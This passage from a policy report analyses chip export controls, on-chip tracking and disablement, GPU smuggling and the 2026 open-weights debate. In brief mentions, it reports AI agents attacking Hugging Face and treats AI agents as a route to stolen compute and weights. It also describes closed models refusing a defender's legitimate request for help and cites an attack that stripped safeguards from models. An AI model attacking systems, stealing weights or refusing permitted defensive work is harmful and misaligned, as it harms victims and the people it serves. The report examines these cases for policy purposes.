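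The Clipper comparison only partly fits. Clipper exposed the contents of people's messages, whereas a security block like the one Petrie proposes would control whether a chip runs and would not need to read its data. Petrie's design is also public, so outside experts can look for mistakes. Nvidia's warning about hackers is harder to answer. An attacker who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences, which would make the off-switch useless. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key could eventually stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals.

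Petrie recommends storing backup keys in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days to allow time to restore a broken service. Longer licences make an outage less harmful but also let someone misusing chips continue for longer after being reported. If licences were valid for a week, both a hospital affected by a failure at the authoriser and a criminal who had been reported could keep using their chips for up to a week.

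Splitting the key among several parties would make it harder to steal. Ansari describes a proposal that would require approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. If five governments must all approve, any one of them can stop every chip. Requiring only three approvals removes that veto, but it also lets a thief unlock every chip with three keys instead of five. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

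Nvidia published its statement shortly after Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). A government that depends on American accelerators may worry that the United States could disable them during a dispute, and might buy less capable chips from another country to avoid that risk. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as politically speculative, whatever its technical prospects. Location checks should be easier to accept because they reveal little more than a rough position and cannot turn a chip off.

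Chips already in use are another limit on these controls. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that wide deployment would take another four years. That makes five and a half to eight years in total. Until then, people misusing models could keep using older hardware such as A100s, which can run Large 4.

How much protection a chip needs depends on who is attacking it. Ansari argues that governments don't need an unbreakable chip, as long as breaking it would cost ordinary companies and criminals more than complying, and a state that tampered with its chips would leave evidence for inspectors to find. Hijackers usually work over the internet and can't physically examine the chip, so physical protection matters less against them than against owners, while sound firmware matters against both.

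### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring data centres. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* cites a Reuters report that the software could estimate which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software became Fleet Intelligence. The data centre's operator installs a small program on each server to send information about the chips to Nvidia's service. Nvidia has published the program's source code and describes it as read-only, meaning it can't change settings or shut anything down.

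Nvidia has since moved towards requiring the software. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an American server supplier with customers in Malaysia who called the new US rules on remote access "another hurdle" but said his firm would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval.

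Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of a world stock equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator who controls the server can disable or remove the program. If it suddenly stopped reporting, Nvidia would at least know that something had changed. The service's ordinary monitoring may help more against hijacking than its location data, because it records how much power each chip uses, which owners could use for workload alerts.

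The US Congress has moved towards requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on them. A revised draft two months later, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted other methods, such as regular audits at the customer's site.

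The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a lighter version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). This version required companies to verify that their chips had not reached China and to report problems, but not to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money. In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a chip security provision to the annual defence bill. The provision begins with a government study of which mechanisms would reliably show that someone had diverted a chip or gained illegal access to it (Huizenga, 2026).

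The Senate's defence bill also included the act. By November the Trump administration had discussed it and two related bills with lawmakers but had endorsed none of them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to put all three in the final package. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

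Eastland says the act directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Fleet Intelligence appears to fit that description, although the department would decide. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The act applies to exports, so it would not require tracking on a server in an American laboratory. Location tracking also would not reveal that someone had hijacked a server in Malaysia, because the server's location would not change.

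## Limits on the sale and export of advanced chips

Location tracking would mainly help the United States enforce its existing limits on who may buy advanced chips. It wrote most of them to hold back China's armed forces and AI companies. The limits barely affect a criminal who hijacks or rents a server in a country where the chips are legal, but they may delay the open-weight models that such a criminal could run.

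### How a sales limit works

A performance threshold determines which chips need a licence, and the government decides which buyers get one. The licence carries conditions that still apply after delivery, such as a ban on military use. The seller usually can't see where a chip went or how it is being used, so if the chips end up with someone else, investigators have to discover it. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) calls export controls on physical chips blunt for this reason. An exporter has no further control once the chip has left, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

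The US measure of performance is TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one H200 ≈ 990 × 16 = 15,840

At 8 bits, the chip performs about twice as many operations per second, so the result is almost the same.

TPP measures arithmetic, but how fast a chip runs a large model depends more on memory bandwidth. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a way to sell H200s to China, limits both. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is at about three-quarters of each limit, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second.

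The exporter must also report how much memory is packaged with the chip, but the rule does not limit this amount, even though memory determines whether a model fits. Eight H200s can hold Mistral Large 4 and run about 70 agents. The rule therefore allows licences for the kind of server that someone would need to misuse a strong open-weight model.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, BIS greatly expanded the licensing requirements for AI chips, particularly for China and companies based there, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS revised the controls a year later. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the controls are meant to restrict China's access to technologies that it could use to modernise its armed forces.

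The 2023 revision also barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China or Macau. It did not specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to supply computing power to China.

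The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out how companies that manufacture and package chips for others should check their customers. Without such checks, a restricted company can have chips made through a designer in another country. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China later told BIS that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, had obtained advanced dies (the bare silicon of a chip) through a gap of this kind.

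The other rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries, and controlled the export of some AI model weights. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, described its purpose as keeping advanced AI away from "malicious actors". This is the closest any of these rules came to addressing misuse, though "malicious actors" can also mean hostile states.

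The Diffusion Rule would still have done little against small groups. According to WilmerHale's comparison with the present limit, a company could have exported chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 24 million without a licence as a low-volume order. That is over 1,500 H200s, more than two and a half times the 576 chips an attacker would need to run agents against 5,000 networks at once. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

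### Licences for H200s

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell H200s to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. On 13 January, it issued a rule that replaced this with case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Sales of each product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what US customers have received since the product went on sale. If a company had shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. Together, those chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about two weeks at 40% of their peak rate.

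Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter claims. According to Morrison Foerster, the government also charges a 25% tariff on chips imported for such sales.

The Chinese buyer has to check its own customers and keep out military users. The exporter has to confirm that the chips are not for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must give BIS a list of any cloud customers from China and seven other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. These checks might expose a weapons laboratory that applied under its own name, but they would be much less likely to expose an ordinary cloud customer who asked an unrestricted model for help with such weapons.

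One licence condition could directly affect open-weight models. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing those weights. But the rule does not mention open-weight releases, and BIS would find it hard to prove which chips a developer in China had used. The condition also covers only weights trained on the licensed chips, so it does not stop customers from running models that others have published.

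The rule's main aim is competitive. BIS justifies it by the security benefits of American leadership in AI, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS statement (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But according to Eastland, Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under these licences and that they should expect no revenue from China. It had still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

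### What changed by December 2026

The rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November restricts large rentals to Chinese companies (see "Customer checks and monitoring by cloud providers"). It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the supplier reports monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

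Congress was preparing to tighten the limits through the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also includes provisions against remote access. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports that the proposed laws would let Congress review export approvals and potentially block deals the administration had already cleared.

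The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. It would direct the administration to impose controls on foreign suppliers such as ASML after a period of negotiation with allies. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing some machines already in China, but the current one would let them ask for US permission. The third bill is the Chip Security Act, described under "Controls built into the chip". As of early December, Congress had not passed the defence package that was to contain all three.

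| Rule or bill | What it limits | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 and 2023 | Sales of advanced chips to China | Military |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Sales worldwide, and some model weights | National security, including keeping AI from "malicious actors" |
| Rule on chip manufacturers, January 2025 | Chips that factories make for unapproved designers | National security, by preventing evasion |
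| H200 rule, January 2026 | Sales of H200s and similar chips to China | Competitive, with a ban on military use |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Large rentals to companies from China and other restricted countries | National security, by preventing evasion |
| AI Overwatch Act (pending) | Sales of Blackwell-class chips, and remote access | Denying China advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act (pending) | Exports without tracking | Preventing smuggling |
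| Match Act (pending) | Sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Limiting China's own chip production |

None of the rules or bills in the table is aimed mainly at private misuse, which explains why their thresholds are so high and why they depend on where a customer is based. They may still affect private misuse.

### Smuggling and front companies

Criminal cases show how chips get past the limits. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, its action against a network that had allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster, front buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, and people at American warehouses replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand and declared the goods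 as "adapters". One defendant, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million from China.

Prosecutors have also described smaller schemes. Four people allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, to buy accelerators and send them to China with fake contracts for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. In California, two people allegedly shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. They had set up their company, ALX Solutions, 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips.

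At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper would buy about 5,300 chips. The total number of smuggled chips depends on how many the authorities miss:

total smuggled ≈ chips found ÷ share that the authorities find

If the prosecutions covered a tenth of all smuggled chips, the 5,300 chips would imply a total of about 53,000; if they covered a hundredth, the total would be about 530,000. Both shares are hypothetical, and prosecutions can't establish the true one because smugglers who aren't caught don't appear in court records. The cases show that organised smuggling took place and that some of it went on for years before anyone was charged, but not whether it replaced most of the chips China lost through the controls or only a small part of them.

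Chinese companies also had less need to smuggle chips while they could rent them. The chips INF Tech rented in Indonesia alone equalled more than two-fifths of the estimate for Operation Gatekeeper. Smuggling and renting both weaken any claim that the controls kept Chinese developers from using any chips above the threshold.

### Chinese models released under the controls

The controls have not prevented Chinese companies from releasing some of the world's strongest open-weight models. By AISI's measure, the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models narrowed while the controls were in force.

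Chinese developers might have come even closer to the leading models without the controls, so their progress does not show that the controls had no effect. They may have trained their models on chips bought before the controls, on weaker chips that remained legal, on rented or smuggled chips, or on accelerators made in China. Estimating the effect of the controls would require knowing how much compute each developer had and how much more it would have bought without them.

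Critics argue that the controls have helped China in the long run by creating a market for its own chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the controls with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. According to the article, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

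The piece gives no source for the Huawei figures, and a count of chips doesn't measure their speed. China might also have built up its own industry without the controls. Still, if the argument is right, it matters for misuse as well as trade. Chinese-made accelerators would lack any tracking or licensing functions that the United States might require on its own companies' chips, unless China required them too.

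### Training a model and running one

A shortage of chips slows training far more than it limits the use of a finished model. A developer with 20,000 H100s or H200s would need about five months for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With the estimated 5,300 chips from Operation Gatekeeper, the same run would take about a year and a half, and by then competitors would probably have released a better model.

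If those 5,300 chips were H200s, they would make more than 660 eight-chip servers, which could support about 46,000 agents at once running Mistral Large 4. One server would use only about 0.2% of the chips. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that a small number of advanced chips in China would not in itself be a strategic concern. That is reasonable if the concern is a rival's ability to train frontier models, but a single server is enough for much of the misuse of an open-weight model.

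Training and running models compete for the same hardware. Heim and Egan warned that Chinese companies could send many small computing jobs to foreign clouds and keep their chips at home free for training. A limit that makes it more expensive to run models can therefore also slow training. However, this affects companies that have too few chips for their plans, not a fraud ring that needs only eight.

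### A stolen server in a permitted country

An export limit applies when a chip crosses a border, changes hands, or is put to a new use that needs a licence. Hijacking a server in Ohio or Lyon does not trigger it, because the chips stay where they are and still belong to the owner who bought them legally. The intruder does not apply for a licence, and investigators looking for diverted chips would find none missing.

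The November rule would not apply to an ordinary renter either. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), whether a licence is needed depends on the end customer, and the rule covers only large amounts of computing for companies with headquarters or a parent in a restricted country.

Most of the world's accelerators belong to a few large American companies, and many of the exposed GPUs in Lava's survey were in the United States. Even an export limit that kept every advanced chip out of China would leave these chips available to thieves.

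Hijacking can also give a restricted country's hackers the computing power that export controls deny them. If Google's suspicions about UNC6508 are right, a group linked to China ran its models on computing power it had neither bought nor rented, so exporters could not have screened it as a customer. Tighter limits might encourage such thefts by making chips harder to get legally.

### How export limits could still reduce misuse

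Licences could favour buyers who protect their servers and check their customers, as the H200 rule attempts. Fewer advanced chips would then go to companies that leave machines open to the internet or rent them out without asking questions, so criminals should have fewer to steal or rent. An attacker who needs 72 servers at once would have more trouble finding them.

Of the 12,000 exposed GPUs that Lava's survey found, about 2,000 were in China. If export limits had kept all of those out of the country and off the internet, about 10,000 would have remained visible to intruders, a sixth fewer. Some of the GPUs in China were probably consumer cards that the controls might not have covered. And as long as manufacturers can sell every chip they make, a chip refused to one buyer goes to another, so the benefit depends on whether the new owner is more careful. Romania, where sales were permitted,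 had about as many exposed GPUs as China.

Export limits could do more by slowing training abroad, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the limits delay the next strong Chinese model by three months, they delay it for every criminal, including those who need only one server for an afternoon and are hardly affected by customer checks and chip thresholds. Defenders have had four to seven months to prepare for such models on cyber tasks, so three more would be a large addition.

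If the controls leave a developer with half the chips it would otherwise have, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the developer reaches that ability roughly eight months late. If the compute needed halves every four months, the delay is roughly four months. These figures overstate the delay for a developer that can copy published methods or concentrate its chips on one project. On cyber tasks, Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models. If they would not have overtaken the closed models without the controls, the delay caused by the controls cannot be longer than that gap, which also has other causes.

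Western companies also publish the weights of strong models. If chip limits delayed the best Chinese models, misusers could turn to Mistral Large 4 or its successors, so the delay would deny them only the extra capability that the Chinese models would have offered. Developers short of chips may even have more reason to publish their weights, because users then supply the computing power that the developer lacks.

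Such a delay would help only against future models. People who have already downloaded GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro can run them on whatever accelerators they can get access to, including the A100s that data centres bought before the first controls.

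## What restricting access protects and what it costs

No single measure covers all five routes to compute. The table shows how each measure would affect someone who wants to run an unrestricted open-weight model.

| Route | Owner-side security | Customer checks | Chip functions | Sales limits | Limits on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cloud account | Stops most: expiring keys, narrow permissions | Misses: the victim passed the check | Misses: the chip looks legitimate | Misses: the cloud bought its chips legally | Slows: only older models to install |
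| Exposed or breached server | Stops most: logins, workload alerts | Misses: no seller is involved | Misses: the chip looks legitimate | Misses: the owner bought legally | Slows: only older models to install |
| Ordinary rental | Misses: the misuser is a paying customer | Slows: large orders only, and buyers can split them | Misses: the cloud keeps its licence | Slows: some foreign renters only | Slows: only older models to rent for |
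| Owned chips | Misses: the misuser is the owner | Misses: no cloud company is involved | Stops: the licence lapses after a report | Slows: small purchases slip through | Slows: only older models to run |
| AI agent | Slows: agents can find new flaws | Slows: the agent needs an identity | Slows: could shut down a hijacked fleet | Misses: the agent buys no chips | Slows: the agent must steal newer weights |

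The chip column applies only to accelerators with expiring licences, and none on sale have them. Owner-side security is the most effective measure against theft and places little burden on honest people, but it does nothing to stop a criminal who rents or owns a server. Limits on releasing weights are the only measure with some effect on every route. They would also take future models away from everyone else, which is why they caused the loudest argument of 2026.

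### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which independent testers placed near Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of an Anthropic model, a practice known as distillation, which Moonshot denied. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

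On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against such limits. The letter also appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 25 signatories. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 four days later, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Amazon eventually signed, but Anthropic did not.

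The letter's signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute.

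Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Meta and Mistral publish such models. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, calls the letter platitudes that the companies could sign without giving anything up. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) also questions whether the support is genuine, though it quotes a start-up executive who objected to a ban. The signatories' financial interest is a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

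Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks it hardly matters whether the weights of that AI are public. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He accepts that open weights make this misuse harder to prevent, but thinks banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones carrying out such attacks.

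Instead of a ban on open-weight models, Amodei proposes that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes this as a narrow line between opposing bans and supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and says this was never his goal.

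The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested. Both oppose a ban and want targeted rules on unlawful distillation. They differ on whether wide access to a capable model helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories say it does, by analogy with open-source software, where many people can inspect the code and report flaws. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more.

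The analogy with open-source software holds for finding problems but not for fixing them. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a corrected version, and users have good reason to install it. When researchers find that an open-weight model gives useful advice on weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. The signatories have a stronger argument when they say that closed models can leak, since stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. But publication makes the weights available for certain, and a closed model may never leak.

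Amodei's plan also has a gap, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Safety tests prevent misuse only if a developer has to withhold a model that fails, and if only American developers had to pass them, a misuser could download a Chinese model instead. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global and that China might agree, because biological weapons threaten it as well. That is plausible for biology, but a government that uses hackers for espionage has less reason to agree to tests of cyber ability.

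The letter calls for more access to compute, and Amodei wants to keep chips from China, but neither text covers who may use an accelerator already in a permitted country.

### Defenders, researchers and the value of delay

An incident from the week before the letter illustrates its signatories' argument. While Hugging Face was dealing with the attack by OpenAI's agents, it asked leading American closed models to analyse the evidence, and they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to ComplexDiscovery. The incident shows how a safeguard on hosted models can hinder the victim of an attack while it is responding, though this is a single case and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. A provider could avoid the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them,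 so the case supports access for defenders more than it supports publishing weights to everyone.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI agents that can attack the defenders' own systems and find the flaws first. Attackers used to be short of skilled people, so they concentrated on valuable targets or sent crude automated attacks to everyone. AI agents make it worthwhile to tailor an attack to a small company, even if most attempts fail. Zhuo and colleagues would confine the defenders' agents to audited practice networks and use what the agents learn to build others that can only defend. They support giving defenders dangerous tools under restrictions, which is compatible with withholding the same tools from the public.

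Safety researchers need both open weights and accelerators. Vetter and colleagues could adjust the internal features of misaligned models only because they had the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models took 17 hours, so a two-week wait for permission to rent the chips would last about twenty times as long as the attack. A control that discouraged such work would leave developers and governments knowing less about how easily safeguards fail.

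Delay is the main benefit that restrictions can offer defenders, and its value depends on how fast they can use it. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems get a fix every *T* months. After a delay of *t* months, the share still vulnerable is:

share still vulnerable = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

A three-month delay leaves 35% of the systems open to attack if *T* is two months, and 92% if *T* is two years. Both values of *T* are illustrative, but they show why the disagreement between Amodei and the signatories may be resolved differently in each field. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines, although some old devices will never receive it. Amodei's example is a virus that someone could quickly turn into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Three months would help a software company a great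 deal but a vaccine programme very little, so a restriction aimed at biology has to last much longer or prevent the misuse altogether.

### Who keeps access

If developers stopped publishing weights, a few companies and the governments that regulate them would decide who could use advanced models and for what. In 2026, the US government used export controls to temporarily shut down a hosted model, Anthropic's Fable 5, as thezvi mentions. Businesses that had built their work on it had no copy to fall back on, but they could have carried on if they had been using a model whose weights they had downloaded.

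Published weights spread power less than the number of downloads suggests, because the number of agents someone can run depends on how many servers they have. At 70 agents per server, a university with one server can run 70 agents and a company with a thousand servers can run 70,000. Limits on accelerators can therefore concentrate power even when every model is free to download, but the effect depends on who faces the limits. Checking customers who use hundreds of chips mostly affects firms that already have a lot of power, while requiring a licence for every server would mostly affect small users.

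The difference between countries is greater still. Gomes cites a 2024 survey which found that only 39 countries hosted a public cloud region, and only 30 of those offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States also had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. A ministry of health in a country without GPUs can either send patients' data to a foreign provider or run a small open-weight model on its own ordinary servers. If future small models were no longer free to download, it would have to keep using ageing ones or depend on a foreign provider.

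Gomes's argument is strong for small models but weaker for the largest. A country without accelerators could run a trillion-parameter model only very slowly, so withholding its weights would take little from that country directly. The country could still lose indirectly, because developers often use large models to train smaller ones. A limit on only the most capable models would let such countries keep most of what they use now.

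Running a model privately also protects confidential work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* lists the analysis of sensitive data, regulated professional work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. A lawyer who runs a model on the firm's own machine need not show a client's documents to anyone. The same privacy protects criminals, and no measure in the table can remove it only for them unless someone first finds out who is using a model and for what purpose.

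Governments could also misuse the controls. Gomes cites researchers who warn that a state able to switch off chips might do so when it found their use inconvenient, for example when they served a competitor's business or a critic's research. As safeguards, Gomes proposes that several parties authorise any shutdown, that every action be logged for outsiders to audit, and that the rules expire unless legislators renew them. Civil society groups would also have seats in the oversight body. These safeguards depend on independent courts and auditors, so they would offer the least protection in countries where abuse is most likely.

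### Where restricted users go

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restrictions can increase the risk they are meant to reduce, because people who lose access turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers, where nobody can monitor them. Gomes calls for "governed alternatives", such as subsidised access to monitored clouds, so that people have a reason to stay where oversight is possible.

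In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Like the smuggling cases, the survey shows that some people break bans, but not how many obey them or whether those who break them do more harm than before.

Displacement makes a restriction counterproductive only under a particular condition. Let *d* be the share of misuse that moves elsewhere, and let *k* be how harmful each displaced case is compared with the same case before the restriction. Total harm rises only if:

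*d* × *k* > 1

If 40% of misusers move, each would have to do more than two and a half times as much harm as before. This could happen when a criminal switches from a hosted model that filters requests to an open-weight model that does not. It is much less likely when the criminal was already running an unrestricted model on a rented server, because the cloud company could see little of that activity. Gomes's warning is therefore a stronger objection to limits that drive people away from monitored services than to limits on publishing dangerous weights.

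Gomes also proposes three starting rules for governed chips. The chips would log large training runs, report regularly to an authority, and tie each highly capable model to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copying. The last rule conflicts with the openness that Gomes defends. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so developers would have to stop publishing usable weights for their most capable models. If they published the weights anyway, people could run the models on older chips that do not enforce the rule.

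Scarcity can also encourage people to find ways to use fewer chips. Gomes points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025 despite export restrictions, reportedly at a fraction of its rivals' cost. Methods that reduce the computing an honest company needs also reduce what a misuser needs, which makes limits on chips less effective. But researchers were finding such savings anyway. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Export controls may have hastened some of this work, but nobody has measured how much.

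Foreign customers may also turn to other chipmakers, such as Huawei. If a remote off-switch drove many of them away, it would mainly control the chips of friendly countries.

### A halt on new accelerators

Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, proposes halting all production and sale of new AI accelerators for training clusters by controlling chip factories and the lithography machines they depend on. This would go much further than any government has. Harpaz argues that open models reach the level of closed ones within a few months to a year and a half, so even perfect safeguards at the leading companies would provide only that much time. Nobody can stop people from sharing ideas or code, but a modern chip factory costs over $20 billion and is almost impossible to hide.

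The post admits that the halt would cost trillions of dollars and disrupt medical imaging and weather modelling. Existing chips would keep running unrestricted models, so the halt would not prevent the misuse that is possible now.

Its effect on future models is also less certain than the post suggests. The world already has more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One million of them, running at 40% of their peak rate, could perform 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in about ten months, a hundred times the level in the 2023 US order, though such a cluster would be very hard to assemble. Knaan Harpaz acknowledges that existing chips might be enough for dangerous training runs, and that better methods might let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

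The halt would hold back open-weight developers more than the big companies, which already have clusters, and Knaan Harpaz regards this as an advantage. It would also freeze the present distribution of computing power while it lasted. A reader who fears uncontrollable AI above all may accept that. For the misuse of open-weight models alone, the halt is a poor fit because it imposes the largest burden of any proposal and leaves every released model and existing server in use.

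### When a restriction pays

A restriction is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds the lawful use it blocks plus the cost of enforcement:

*N* × *p* × *H* > *B* + *E*

*N* is the number of misuse cases a year, *p* is the share of them that the restriction prevents, allowing for misusers who move elsewhere, and *H* is the average harm per case. *B* is the value of the lawful use that the restriction blocks or delays, and *E* is the cost of enforcement. The table applies these terms to an identity check on everyone who rents an eight-chip server. All the values are invented.

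| Input | Invented value | What could inform the real value |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, misuse cases a year | 100 | Investigations, though they miss private use |
| *p*, share prevented | 30% | Comparing misuse before and after a check |
| *H*, average harm per case | $1 million | Losses in known cases, which exclude the worst possible ones |
| *B*, lawful use blocked or delayed | $15 million (100,000 customers at $150 each) | Surveys of customers, lost orders |
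| *E*, enforcement | $10 million | Providers' accounts, the experience of banks |

The check costs $25 million and prevents 30% of cases (30 cases), a benefit of $30 million, so its net benefit is a small $5 million. It would break even if it prevented 25% of cases. At 20%, the benefit would fall to $20 million, less than the check costs.

The average harm per case is the least known of these inputs, because one very rare disaster can outweigh everything else. If one misuse case in a million causes a trillion dollars of harm, the average rises by $1 million and the benefit of the check doubles to $60 million. If the true rate is one case in 100,000, the average rises to $11 million and the benefit to $330 million. With 100 cases a year, the first rate means one disaster every 10,000 years and the second means one every 1,000. Past incidents could not show which rate is correct, yet the benefit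 is more than five times as large at the higher rate.

This is the usual argument for strict limits, and it has a weakness. It assumes that the check prevents the same share of disasters as of ordinary crimes. Someone determined to start an epidemic may need one server for an afternoon and will take more trouble to get it than a fraudster would. If the check stops 30% of the fraudsters and none of the would-be mass murderers, the disasters add nothing to its benefit, which stays at $30 million. The calculation therefore has to treat each kind of misuse separately:

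*N*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub>*H*<sub>1</sub> + *N*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*H*<sub>2</sub> + … > *B* + *E*

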